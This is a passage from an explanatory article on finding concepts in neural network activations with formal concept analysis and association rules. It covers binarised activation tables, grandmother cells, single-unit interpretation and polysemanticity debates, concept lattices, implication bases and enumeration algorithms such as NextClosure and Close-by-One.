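# Finding concepts in neuron activations with formal concept analysis and association rules

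## What would count as a concept in a table of neuron activations?

Formal concept analysis and association-rule mining are two methods for finding structure in tables of yes-or-no data, such as a record of which customers bought which goods. Neither was developed to study neural networks, but researchers have since applied both to activity inside artificial networks and to recordings from brains, hoping to find the categories that people think in, such as "face" or "wheel". If the same few parts of a network become active whenever the input contains a face, and stay inactive otherwise, those parts probably have something to do with faces, though it is much harder to say exactly what.

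### From a network to a table of crosses

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many smaller ones, called units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight set during training, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. The output is a single number, the unit's activation. Many networks use a fixed function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Units are arranged in layers. The first layer works on the input itself, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and each later layer works on the activations of the layer before it. The last layer is the output layer, which in an image classifier has one unit for each class. The layers between the input and the output layer are called hidden layers.

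Much of the literature uses "neuron" to mean a unit in a network, although a neuron in a brain is a cell. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023), a survey of methods for explaining what networks have learned, also uses the word for the filters of convolutional networks, which count as units too. A filter is a small pattern-matcher that the network slides across an image. It produces a number at every position, so to get one number per image, you have to condense them, for instance by keeping the largest.

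To build the table, a researcher picks a layer and a set of inputs, runs each input through the network and records the activation of every unit in the layer. Each input gets a row and each unit a column. The tables can be large. In *Conceptual Views of Neural Networks*, Hirth and Hanika (2022) built them for twenty-four image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They ran 100,000 test images through each classifier and recorded the activations of the last hidden layer, which had between 1,024 and 4,096 units. The smallest table therefore held roughly 100 million numbers and the largest roughly 400 million.

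A table of neuron activations depends on the inputs as much as on the network. If a unit is active only on violins and the inputs include no violins, its column shows no activity.

In their basic forms, formal concept analysis and association rule mining both need a yes or no in each cell of the table. To make this activation table, the researcher has to binarise the activations by choosing a threshold, putting a cross in each cell where the activation is above it, and leaving the other cells blank. *What's in the Box?* (Fischer, Oláh and Vreeken, 2021), which looks for rules linking the units of one layer to those of another, gives two reasons for accepting this step. Crosses allow readable statements such as "when these two units are active, that one usually is too", and zero is an obvious threshold with ReLU. The paper also acknowledges that activations of 0.1 and 40 both become crosses,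 although later layers may depend on the difference. With other activation functions there may be no obvious threshold, and choosing one becomes a research problem in its own right.

### Four images and three units

In *Interpreting the Neural Code with Formal Concept Analysis* (2008), Endres and Földiák explained the idea with a table of four images and three invented neurons. They meant brain cells, but the neurons in the table could just as well be units of an artificial network.

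| | n1 | n2 | n3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| monkey face | × | × | |
| monkey hand | | × | |
| human face | × | | |
| spider | | | × |

Unit n1 is active only on the two faces, and almost anyone who sees its column will think "face". Unit n2 picks out the two pictures of monkeys. Only the monkey face has crosses in both columns, so n1 and n2 together identify "monkey face", a special case of both "face" and "monkey". The spider activates one unit, which no other image activates. The reader infers these categories and their small hierarchy from a few row labels and five crosses, since the table doesn't list them as categories.

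The category "hand" is missing because no group of active units singles out the monkey hand. Its only active unit, n2, is also active on the monkey face. To isolate the hand, a reader also has to use the blank for n1, describing the hand as "n2 active and n1 inactive". Hirth and Hanika allowed such descriptions by giving every unit a second column, with a cross wherever the unit is inactive. Whether "hand" is in the table therefore depends partly on whether the analyst counts inactivity as a feature, which the network doesn't determine.

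### The two sides of a concept

Philosophers have long described a concept as having an extension, the collection of things it covers, and an intension, the collection of features those things share. The more features a concept requires, the fewer things it covers. For example, "monkey face" requires more features than "face" and covers fewer things. In the small table, two images have a cross for n1, but only one has crosses for both n1 and n2.

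The mathematician Rudolf Wille built formal concept analysis on this old idea. A formal concept is a set of things and a set of features that determine each other. *Formal Concept Analysis as Mathematical Theory of Concepts and Concept Hierarchies* (Wille, 2005) illustrates this with a table of English words for bodies of water, from "puddle" to "sea", and eight features such as "running" and "maritime". One formal concept in the table covers tarn, lake, pool, sea and lagoon, whose shared features are "natural", "stagnant" and "constant". English has no everyday word for exactly that group, but the group still counts as a formal concept because Wille treats a formal concept as a unit of extension and intension independent of any name.

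Wille proposed hierarchies of concepts to give lattice theory, which studies a certain kind of ordered structure, something concrete to describe. In *Restructuring Lattice Theory* (1982, reprinted in 2009), he complained that the field was producing plenty of results by "elaborate mental gymnastics" while its links to the outside world grew weaker. Association rules came from retail. Bar codes had made it possible for shops to store what each customer bought on each visit, and Agrawal, Imielinski and Swami (1993), in *Mining Association Rules between Sets of Items in Large Databases*, wanted to extract statements such as "90 per cent of purchases that include bread and butter also include milk". They tried their algorithm on 46,873 transactions from a large retailer, with the store's 63 departments as the columns. An activation table has the same form as the shop's records, with inputs in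 place of customers' baskets and units in place of goods. *On Interpretability and Similarity in Concept-Based Machine Learning* (Kwuida and Ignatov, 2021) points out that formal concept analysis and association rule mining work on the same kind of table, and that some of the groupings they look for are identical under different names.

The columns in Wille's table of lakes are labeled with words, so a reader who sees "natural, stagnant, constant" understands the group even if no single word fits it. But the columns of an activation table have only serial numbers, and a reader can't tell from "n1 and n2" what the inputs in a group have in common. Someone has to look at the inputs and work that out. To compare a human concept with the table, we first have to turn the concept into a set. "Face" becomes the set of inputs to which people would apply the word, and we measure how well that set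 matches the inputs that activate some unit or group of units.

### Is it there, can people name it, and does the network use it?

Saying that a network "has the concept of a face" conflates three questions: whether the activations contain a pattern, whether people can name it, and whether the network uses it to produce its output. The answer can be yes to any one of these and no to the others.

Presence is the easiest to establish if it means only a pattern of crosses, which can be counted, but such patterns also appear in meaningless data. Endres and Földiák filled in tables of ten images and ten cells at random, and when each image activated half of the cells, the tables produced many formal concepts. Absence is also hard to infer from a table. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) give the example of the retina in *Use and usability*, a review of what philosophers, neuroscientists and computer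 scientists mean by "representation". The signals leaving the eye contain the information about which object a person is looking at, since the rest of the brain has nothing else to work from, yet no simple readout can extract it from them. A layer may likewise contain information about faces although no unit, and no group of active units, corresponds to "face".

The four images in the table do not settle what each neuron stands for. The column of n1 matches both "face" and "two eyes" perfectly, and adding a face in profile might decide between them. Unit n3 could stand for "spider", "eight legs" or merely "no primate in the picture". More inputs narrow the choice but never quite reduce it to one name. Baker and colleagues describe the same problem in real cells, found in the part of the cortex where visual processing begins, that are active when a bright patch lies next to a dark one. Such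 a cell could stand for an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects or a scrap of texture, and it stands for all three if carrying information is all that counts.

Naming a concept also takes knowledge from outside the table. Hirth and Hanika supplied it for classifiers of fruit and vegetable photographs by listing the colour, shape and biological family of each kind of fruit, then searching for units that went with those features. In one of their examples, when three particular units are all inactive, the fruit is orange-coloured only about 54 per cent of the time, which is a very loose fit for a name. There is some evidence, though, that observers don't simply imagine the names. Working with recordings from a monkey's visual cortex, Endres and Földiák randomly reassigned the images to the recorded responses. Every formal concept kept the same cells and the same place in the hierarchy,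 and only the pictures belonging to it changed. An observer who did not know about the shuffle could no longer find labels such as "face" or "round". Endres and Földiák presented the check as preliminary, and it is a modest one, but it shows that a formal concept can be present in the table without being nameable.

An activation table cannot show whether the network uses a concept. Suppose the layer after n1, n2 and n3 gives n2 a weight of zero. The table stays the same and "monkey" is as easy to read off as before, but the network's output does not depend on it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collect real cases in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Researchers can read the category of a seen object from activity across large parts of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people go on to categorise the object. Language models encode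 grammatical properties that the task they were trained on does not require. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) argues that calling brain activity a representation adds the claim that other regions read the information out, which finding the information does not establish. Endres and Földiák left open whether real brains use the structures they had found.

The direct way to test whether a network uses a unit is to interfere with that unit. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports such an experiment on a network that classifies photographs by scene. Many of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer matched nameable things, including 51 classes of object, although the training data contained no object labels. The experimenters then ranked the units by how much each mattered to a given scene class. Removing the top 20 together reduced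 accuracy on that class to near chance, but accuracy stayed high when they removed the other 492 instead. For "ski resort", the four units whose individual removal reduced accuracy most matched things one would expect to see at a ski resort, so those units were both nameable and used by the network.

A network can be using a unit even if removing it has little visible effect. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing a single unit from an image classifier hardly changes its overall accuracy but badly damages its accuracy on a few classes, so the unit would seem unused to anyone who measured only overall accuracy. Hu and colleagues also note that when researchers disable a component of a language model, later components sometimes partly compensate, to a degree that varies from input to input.

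## What did the first attempts to find concepts in single neurons show?

The simplest place to look for a concept is a single column of the activation table. If one unit is active only on faces, there is no need to combine units to find that concept. The hope of finding such units came from brain research.

### Grandmother cells

By 1972 physiologists had found cells in the frog's eye that fire when a small dark spot moves past, and cells in the cat's visual cortex that fire in response to edges at a particular angle. That year, in *Single Units and Sensation*, Horace Barlow extended this idea of selective cells to the highest stages of perception. He proposed that what a person perceives at any moment depends on a few active cells out of a very large population, each standing for something about as complex as the meaning of a word.

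A caricature of this idea already existed. Around 1969, the neurophysiologist Jerome Lettvin told his students about an imaginary surgeon who removed every cell in a patient's brain that responded to the patient's mother, and then moved on to grandmothers. The term "grandmother cell" comes from this joke. *An Application of Formal Concept Analysis to Neural Decoding* (Endres, Földiák and Priss, 2008) defines it as a hypothetical neuron whose only purpose is to become active when someone sees, hears or thinks about their grandmother. Barlow's proposal was milder, since he expected several cells to be active at once, which allows the same number of cells to represent more things. Ten cells can represent at most ten things if each cell helps represent only one, but they have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations if any combination of active cells can stand for something.

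The best-known evidence for very selective cells came from eight patients with epilepsy, whose surgeons had placed electrodes in their brains to find where the seizures started. *Invariant Visual Representation by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports recordings from these electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory. Each patient first saw about 90 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, and later saw three to eight different pictures of each one that had produced a response. The electrodes picked up 993 signals, about a third from single cells and the rest from small clusters of cells. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded to the same person, landmark, animal or object across different pictures. One cell fired at photographs of Jennifer Aniston but hardly at all at the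 other pictures, including some of her with Brad Pitt. Another fired at photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in her Catwoman mask and her name in text.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that they had found grandmother cells, partly because some of the cells responded to more than one person. Also, if each cell responded to only one person, 90 pictures would almost never include that person, so finding matches this quickly suggests that each cell responds to many things that were not in the pictures. Waydo and colleagues (2006) later used this argument to estimate that a cell in this region responds to roughly half a per cent of the things a person can recognise, which is very selective but still amounts to dozens of people and objects.

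The other 861 signals matched none of the pictures, which may be due as much to the choice of pictures as to the cells. A researcher interviewed in the Kempner Institute's *Kempner Researchers Harness Generative AI to Reveal What Neurons "Want"* calls the usual way of choosing test images a trap because scientists rely on their own visual intuitions and may miss the patterns that cells respond to most strongly.

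### Features that nobody put in

In an artificial network, a researcher can record every unit and choose from millions of inputs. An early success, Geoffrey Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986), used only 104 facts, taken from two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. Given a person and a relationship such as "father", the network had to produce the right relative. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input contained no information about anyone's age or nationality. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts, and it got most of the other four right.

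The network had to pass all the information it used about the person in the question through six hidden units. After training, one unit separated the English from the Italians, another tracked which generation a person belonged to, and a third tracked the branch of the family. These features help with the task because a person's father always has the same nationality and is one generation up. Hinton could read the features from the weights between each person's input unit and the hidden units, so his interpretation covered all 24 people, which is rarely possible in larger networks. He also interpreted the units together. The network represented a person by a pattern across all six, and a feature such as "English" or "oldest generation" was only one part of that pattern.

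Inspired by the grandmother cell, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) asked in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* whether a network could learn a unit for faces without labels. They took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained a nine-layer network with a billion connections to reproduce the frames. Training took three days on 1,000 machines. To find a face unit, they ran 37,000 test images, 13,026 of which showed faces, through the network and tried 20 thresholds on every unit.

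The best unit distinguished faces from other images with 81.7 per cent accuracy. Answering "no face" every time would have scored 64.8 per cent, and the best of 100,000 simple filters scored 74 per cent. When Le and colleagues removed the training frames in which a standard face detector found a face and trained the network again, the best unit scored only 72.5 per cent. This is good evidence that the original unit became selective because of the faces in its training data. The best unit for human bodies reached about 77 per cent, and the best for cat faces about 75 per cent.

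Google's network had discovered cats, as newspapers reported, but its units matched concepts only loosely. Even the face unit misclassified about 6,800 of the 37,000 images, and Le and colleagues had chosen both the unit and its threshold for how well they performed on those same images.

### What the top of the ranking leaves out

Le and colleagues also looked at the 48 test images that activated the face unit most, and saw faces. This is the standard way to interpret a unit. Researchers run a large collection of inputs through the network, sort them by the unit's activation, and name what the top few dozen have in common. The method takes little effort, works for both images and text, and doesn't need a list of concepts prepared in advance. In the activation table, though, it amounts to setting the threshold so high that only a few dozen crosses remain in one column, and ignoring all the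 other columns. It therefore misses the unit's weaker activations and everything the other units do on the same inputs.

In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, Szegedy and colleagues (2013) applied the procedure to random combinations of units. They gave every unit in a layer a random weight, added up the weighted activations and ranked images by the total. The top images seemed to share a theme just as often as a single unit's top images did, both for handwritten digits and for photographs. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that meaning is in the layer as a whole and that single units have no special status.

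Szegedy and colleagues judged the themes by eye, which may explain their result, since people are good at finding a theme in any handful of similar pictures. If so, the result is stronger evidence against the ranking procedure than against single units. Later work with network dissection, which compares units with labelled regions of images, supports this explanation, because random combinations of units matched far fewer labelled concepts than the original units did.

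Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) judged units more carefully in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. They compared two networks of identical design. One had learned to recognise 1,000 kinds of object, and the other to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedroom or street, without any labels for the objects in them. To find which part of a photograph activated a unit, they covered a small patch in each of about 5,000 positions and recorded how much the activation changed. In the last convolutional layer, the regions that affected a unit's activation were about 72 pixels across, although a unit could receive input from a region 195 pixels across.

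Paid workers then saw the 60 image regions that activated a unit most. They named the common theme, marked the images that did not fit it, and said whether the theme was a colour, a texture, a surface, an object part, an object or a scene. They could submit an answer only if they rejected three planted images that did not activate the unit. For about 60 per cent of the units in each layer, more than three quarters of the images fitted the theme. Simple elements and colours dominated the early layers, and the scene network had more units for whole objects than the network trained on objects.

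This makes sense because rooms and streets differ largely in what they contain. When Zhou and colleagues removed as much as they could from bedroom photographs while the scene network still classified them correctly, the bed remained in 87 per cent of cases.

The workers' scores measure precision, the share of a unit's top images that fit its name. A unit whose top 60 images all show lamps could score 100 per cent even if it were inactive on most lamps, or moderately active on thousands of pictures without one. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) tested for these failures in several image classifiers, including networks whose units others had described as object detectors. Even the most selective units missed many examples of their object, responded to many images without it, or both. The name "lamp" may therefore fairly describe what a unit responds to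 most, even if the unit is not a lamp detector.

Testing the name on new inputs partly solves this problem. According to Lee and colleagues, Na and colleagues did this for text. They broke the sentences that most activated a unit into short phrases, repeated each phrase to make an artificial sentence, and measured which phrases activated the unit on their own. The phrases still come only from the top-ranked sentences, so the method never tests phrases that activate the unit only moderately.

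### Deleting the selective units

Perhaps the clearest match between a single unit and a nameable concept in this period was a sentiment unit in a text network. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then trained a simple classifier to tell positive from negative reviews by the network's activations, and found that it relied mostly on one unit. On a standard collection of film reviews, a threshold on that unit alone classified 92.3 per cent correctly, against 92.9 per cent for a classifier that used all 4,096. Fixing the unit's activation by hand while the network generated text made the reviews positive or negative accordingly, which showed that the network used the unit.

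Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) then removed the sentiment unit. A classifier using the remaining units was about as accurate as before, and one using 100 randomly chosen units was more accurate than one using the sentiment unit alone. The sentiment unit was enough to classify sentiment, but many other units contained the same information.

In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos and colleagues (2018) tested whether image classifiers in general rely more on highly selective units than on less selective ones. They scored each unit's selectivity as (a − b) / (a + b), where a is the unit's average activation on the class it responds to most and b is its average activation over all the other classes. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and a unit that is active on only one class scores 1. On average, deleting units with high scores hurt performance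 no more than deleting units with low scores.

Part of the reply is that overall accuracy can hide damage to a few classes, as the ablation experiment from the same year showed. The selectivity score is also narrow. A unit that is active only on wheels will respond to cars, buses and bicycles, so it gets a mediocre score even though people can immediately name what it detects. A follow-up by Leavitt and Morcos (2020) is harder to answer. They penalised selectivity during training and cut it by a factor of 2.5 in one image classifier without losing accuracy. Apparently, networks often develop units that stand for a single class but can do without them.

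### The unit for cats and cars

Other units could not be matched to a single concept. In an image classifier called InceptionV1, one unit is active on the faces of cats and on the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) cited it as an example of a polysemantic unit in arguing that single units are the wrong way to divide up a network. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that networks pack unrelated features into the same units because the features rarely occur together. Units in language models seemed even harder to name. In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 write short explanations for the 307,200 units of an older model, GPT-2 XL. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 units, or 1.7 per cent. A unit's top images can also be mixed. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic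 Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, measured how cleanly these images split into groups with different meanings, and found much more splitting in the later layers of an image classifier than in the earlier ones.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had co-written the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car unit famous and later worked on OpenAI's explanation project, argued that he and others had misread the evidence. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes the unit as a detector of V shapes, such as a cat's pointed face or the front of a car seen at an angle. This description fits inputs that "cats and cars" does not. The Hindustan Times, in *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), reports that the unit also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to HeadTopics, in *New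 AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision of 30 October says that the unit still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

Cammarata's claims about language models are broader and less certain. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model. The audit treats the positive and negative sides of each unit as separate "poles". It estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In a random sample of 500 units from GPT-2 XL, Cammarata finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent. Mowshowitz warns against directly comparing figures like this with the 1.7 per cent of 2023. The older test measured whether a short explanation could predict a unit's activations, which is a stricter standard than having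 one main meaning.

Whether a unit has one meaning depends on what counts as one meaning. Cammarata describes a unit that first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalisation and treats the result as one concept with offshoots. Each step is easy to follow, but the steps happened during training, and someone who had only the unit's column in the activation table would see two unrelated groups of inputs. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, considers the definition too loose, as IBTimes UK reported in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). The V-shape example is stronger because it gives a single description that anyone can test on new images.

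Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, offer a way to state what the two sides disagree about. They treat the set of inputs that activate a unit as a concept, whether or not people have a word for it. Whether the unit is polysemantic then depends on the words used to describe it. For example, the same unit has two meanings if it is described with "cat" and "car", but only one if it is described with "V shape".

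### From one unit to several

Even if Cammarata is right about the V shape, the unit's activation doesn't distinguish a cat from a car. The network classifies cats and cars differently, so it must also use other units. Nanda makes a similar point about safety in the Hindustan Times. A unit for pointed objects might contribute to something quite different when another unit is also active, and reading each unit separately would not reveal this.

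Brain researchers have also been moving away from studying single neurons. In an announcement of a 2026 study by Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, the neuroscientist Stefano Fusi said that researchers in his field had spent decades studying neurons one at a time and had discarded those whose responses they could not understand.

The alternative is to describe each input by the whole set of units it activates, as n1 and n2 together identified the monkey face in the table of four images. A set of units can be more specific than any one of them. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, one unit is active on both tigers and cars, but tigers also activate two other units, so requiring all three to be active can exclude the cars.

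But nobody can inspect every combination of units. The last convolutional layer of Zhou and colleagues' scene network has 256 units, few enough for a patient person to look through the top images for each. The same layer has 32,640 pairs of units and more than 2.7 million groups of three.

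## How does formal concept analysis turn activations into a hierarchy?

Many combinations of units are active on exactly the same inputs. Formal concept analysis keeps only the largest combination for each group of inputs, which leaves fewer to inspect. In the table of four images, no image activates both n1 and n3, both n2 and n3, or all three units. These three combinations share the same empty group of images, so only the combination of all three units is kept. That leaves six of the eight possible combinations (counting the one with no units), which the method then orders from general to specific.

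### From inputs to units and back

Mathematicians write the table as a triple (G, M, I) and call it a formal context. G is a set of objects, M is a set of attributes, and I contains the pair (g, m) whenever object g has attribute m. In an activation table, the objects are the inputs, the attributes are the units, and I is the list of crosses.

Two operations lead from one side of the table to the other, and both have a prime as their symbol. For a set A of inputs, A′ is the set of units active on every input in A. For a set B of units, B′ is the set of inputs that activate every unit in B:

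A′ = {m ∈ M | (g, m) ∈ I for all g ∈ A}

B′ = {g ∈ G | (g, m) ∈ I for all m ∈ B}

If A contains the monkey face and the human face, A′ is {n1}, since n1 is the only unit active on both. Conversely, {n1}′ is the same two images. A formal concept is a pair (A, B) like this, with A′ = B and B′ = A. A is its extent and B is its intent. In the table, a formal concept with at least one input and one unit is a rectangle full of crosses, possibly after reordering rows and columns, and adding any other row or column would include a blank.

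The human face activates only n1, which is also active on the monkey face, so the human face alone is not an extent. The closure of a set A, written A″, is the smallest extent that contains A. It consists of the inputs that activate every unit active on all of A, so the closure of the human face is the set of both faces. A closure always contains the original set, adding inputs to a set never shrinks its closure, and taking the closure again changes nothing. The human face and the monkey hand have no active unit in common, so their closure is all four images, including the spider.

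### The six concepts

For small tables, *Explaining Data with Formal Concept Analysis*, by Ganter, Rudolph and Stumme, recommends a method that needs only pencil and paper. It works because every extent is the overlap of some columns. The first step is to list the images that have a cross in each column: {monkey face, human face} for n1, {monkey face, monkey hand} for n2 and {spider} for n3. The next step is to take the overlap of every pair of groups and add it to the list if it is new. The groups for n1 and n2 share only the monkey face, which adds {monkey face}, and neither shares an image with the group for n3, which adds the empty group. Further overlaps produce nothing new, so the last step is to add the group of all four images.

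For each of the six groups, we look up which units are active on all its images. The empty group gets all three units because it has no image on which a unit could be inactive.

| Possible name | Extent | Intent | Labels in the short version |
|---|---|---|---|
| (anything) | all four images | none | none |
| face | monkey face, human face | n1 | human face, n1 |
| monkey | monkey face, monkey hand | n2 | monkey hand, n2 |
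| spider | spider | n3 | spider, n3 |
| monkey face | monkey face | n1, n2 | monkey face |
| (nothing) | none | n1, n2, n3 | none |

In a diagram of the hierarchy, each concept is a circle. "Anything" is at the top, with "face", "monkey" and "spider" in a row beneath it. "Monkey face" is below "face" and "monkey", with a line to each. "Nothing" is at the bottom, with lines to "monkey face" and "spider".

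With full labelling, every circle shows its concept's whole extent and intent, which soon becomes unreadable. Reduced labelling, the short version in the table, writes each name only once. An image goes at the most specific concept that contains it, and a unit goes at the most general concept whose intent includes it. Readers can still recover a concept's full extent from the images written at its circle or anywhere below, and its full intent from the units written there or anywhere above. Even so, Ganter and colleagues find that diagrams usually stop being readable at around 50 concepts.

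Full labelling shows the images that activate at least the units in the intent, whereas reduced labelling shows only the images that activate those units and no others. In the reduced labelling, the monkey hand is therefore the only image next to n2, which is the closest this diagram comes to a category for hands. Endres, Földiák and Priss (2010), in *An application of formal concept analysis to semantic neural decoding*, consider the full extent the more plausible category for a brain to use. A cell that reads the full extent needs connections only to the cells in the intent, whereas a cell that reads the reduced list would also have to detect that all the other cells are silent.

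If the network had a fourth unit, n4, that was active only on the monkey face, the diagram would keep its six circles and seven lines, with n4 added as a label at "monkey face". The hierarchy is the same whether a dedicated unit or a combination of two less specific units represents the concept, so the method can find a concept without assuming that the network has a separate unit for it.

### Why the concepts form a lattice

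One concept is a subconcept of another if its extent lies inside the other's extent. In symbols, (A₁, B₁) ≤ (A₂, B₂) if A₁ ⊆ A₂, which is equivalent to B₂ ⊆ B₁. Concepts lower in the diagram therefore have fewer inputs and more units than the concepts above them that they are connected to.

Any two concepts have a greatest common subconcept, their meet. Its extent is the overlap of their extents, so the meet of "face" and "monkey" is "monkey face". They also have a least common superconcept, their join, whose intent is the overlap of their intents. "Face" and "monkey" share no units, so their join is "anything". The two extents together contain only the three primate pictures, but taking the closure adds the spider.

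No concept in the table corresponds to "primate" because no unit or group of active units separates the primates from the spider. If every unit also gets Hirth and Hanika's second column for inactivity, "primate" becomes a concept, because n3 is inactive on exactly the three primate pictures. The number of concepts rises from six to eleven. Some of the other new concepts, such as the group containing only the monkey hand and the spider, are hard to name except as "not a face".

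A lattice is an ordered set in which any two members have a meet and a join. In a complete lattice, every collection of members has both. Concepts always form a complete lattice. The inputs common to several extents are the inputs that activate all the units in all the intents, so they form an extent themselves, which is the extent of the meet. The extent of the join is the smallest extent that contains all the given ones. It is the overlap of every extent that contains them, and there is always at least one such extent, the set of all inputs.

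Conversely, every complete lattice is the concept lattice of some table, apart from the names of its members, according to what Ganter and colleagues call the basic theorem of the field. Any table of crosses yields a lattice, so obtaining one from a network's activations is not a discovery about the network. Only the particular lattice, and the inputs it groups together, can be informative.

### Concepts with more than one parent

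In the diagram, "monkey face" has two parents, "face" and "monkey". Hierarchical clustering sorts similar items into groups and those groups into larger groups, but most methods produce a tree, in which each group has at most one parent.

A common kind of clustering begins by joining the two items that differ least. The monkey face differs from the human face in one unit, n2, and from the monkey hand in one unit, n1, so the algorithm has to choose between the two pairs arbitrarily. The resulting tree has a branch for faces and none for monkeys if it joins the two faces, but splits the faces across branches if it joins the two monkey pictures. The lattice contains both groupings.

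Kwuida and Ignatov describe a concept lattice as a kind of hierarchical clustering with multiple inheritance. They also point out that every group in a lattice comes with the attributes its members share, whereas a clustering algorithm may put two images together without indicating why. Endres and Földiák criticised an earlier study of brain recordings for forcing cell responses into a tree whether or not the data had that shape.

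A drawback of formal concept analysis is that it can produce many more groups than a tree. A tree that joins ten images two at a time has 19 groups, counting the single images. A table of ten images and ten units can have up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 concepts. It reaches this limit if each image activates all the units except one, and that unit is different for each image.

### Rules without exceptions

The lattice also contains rules about the units. An implication X → Y holds if every input that activates all the units in X also activates all the units in Y, or in symbols X′ ⊆ Y′. To check an implication in the diagram, we find the highest circle that is at or below every circle where a unit in X is written. X implies every unit written at that circle or above it. For n1 and n3, this is the bottom circle, and n2 is above it, so {n1, n3} → {n2} holds.

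The rule {n1, n3} → {n2} holds only because no image activates both n1 and n3, so there can be no counterexample. It is therefore not a finding about n2. Similarly, {n2, n3} → {n1} holds only because no image activates both n2 and n3. Both rules reflect the fact that n3 is never active along with n1 or n2.

For more ordinary implications we need a richer table. Ignatov (2017), in *Introduction to Formal Concept Analysis and Its Applications in Information Retrieval*, uses four shapes and four properties:

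| | three corners | four corners | right angle | equal sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equilateral triangle | × | | | × |
| right-angled triangle | × | | × | |
| rectangle | | × | × | |
| square | | × | × | × |

Even this small table has 46 valid implications in which the right side adds something to the left. All of them follow from just three:

- four corners → right angle
- right angle, equal sides → four corners
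- three corners, four corners, right angle → equal sides

This is the canonical basis, or Duquenne–Guigues basis, the smallest set of implications from which all the others follow. We can find it by going through the sets of attributes from small to large and looking for sets that are not closed, meaning that they imply something they do not contain. Such a set becomes the left side of a rule only if it contains everything implied by the smaller left sides within it. For example, "four corners" becomes a left side because it implies a right angle. The set "four corners, equal sides" is not a left side because it lacks the right angle that the first rule implies.

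Formally, a set P is a pseudo-intent if P ≠ P″ and Q″ ⊆ P for every pseudo-intent Q ⊊ P. The basis has one rule for each pseudo-intent P: P implies the attributes that P″ adds. No smaller set of rules implies every rule that holds in the table, but the number of pseudo-intents can grow exponentially with the table's size, as *Knowledge Cores in Large Formal Contexts* (2020) points out.

The first rule in the basis is false in general, since a slanted parallelogram has four corners and no right angle. It holds here because the table contains no such shape. Similarly, an implication between units describes only the inputs someone chose to run, and one new input can refute it. Association rules, covered in a later section, allow exceptions.

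### How an algorithm finds every concept

Computing the closure of every combination of units and discarding the duplicates quickly becomes impractical, because the number of combinations doubles with each additional unit and every new result has to be compared with a growing list. Bernhard Ganter's NextClosure algorithm avoids the list. It generates the closed sets in a fixed order, similar to counting upwards in binary, and computes each one from the one before, so it needs to store only one set at a time. Ganter published the algorithm in a 1984 technical report, which *Formal Concept Analysis Algorithms* (Priss, 2007) describes as hard to find.

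Kuznetsov's Close-by-One uses a related idea and is easier to follow by hand. *LCM from FCA Point of View* (Janostik, Konecny and Krajča, 2020) describes it as a search through combinations of units. The algorithm numbers the units, starts with none, and repeatedly adds one with a higher number than the last one added. After each addition, it finds the images that activate all the chosen units, and then all the units active on every one of those images. If this closure brings in a new unit with a lower number than the one just added, the algorithm rejects the result, because it finds the same concept by another route. Otherwise it records the concept and continues from there.

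On the four images, the algorithm goes through these steps:

| Units chosen | Images that activate them all | Closure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | all four | none | record |
| n1 | monkey face, human face | n1 | record |
| n1, n2 | monkey face | n1, n2 | record |
| n1, n2, n3 | none | n1, n2, n3 | record |
| n1, n3 | none | n1, n2, n3 | reject, because n2 comes before n3 |
| n2 | monkey face, monkey hand | n2 | record |
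| n2, n3 | none | n1, n2, n3 | reject, because n1 comes before n3 |
| n3 | spider | n3 | record |

The algorithm records each of the six concepts exactly once, without looking anything up in a list. With only three units it saves no work, since it computes eight closures for eight combinations. In larger tables, a closure often adds several higher-numbered units at once, and the algorithm skips the combinations in between. Rejecting a combination also rules out all the larger ones that would have grown from it. Janostik and colleagues found that LCM, a fast algorithm for finding goods that shoppers buy together, is basically Close-by-One with extra speedups.

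Ignatov gives the same upper limit on the running time of NextClosure and Close-by-One. The limit is proportional to |G|² × |M| × |L|, where |G| is the number of inputs, |M| the number of units and |L| the number of concepts. The analyst chooses how many inputs and units to include, but the number of concepts depends on the pattern of crosses and can be very large.

### Sparse and dense activity

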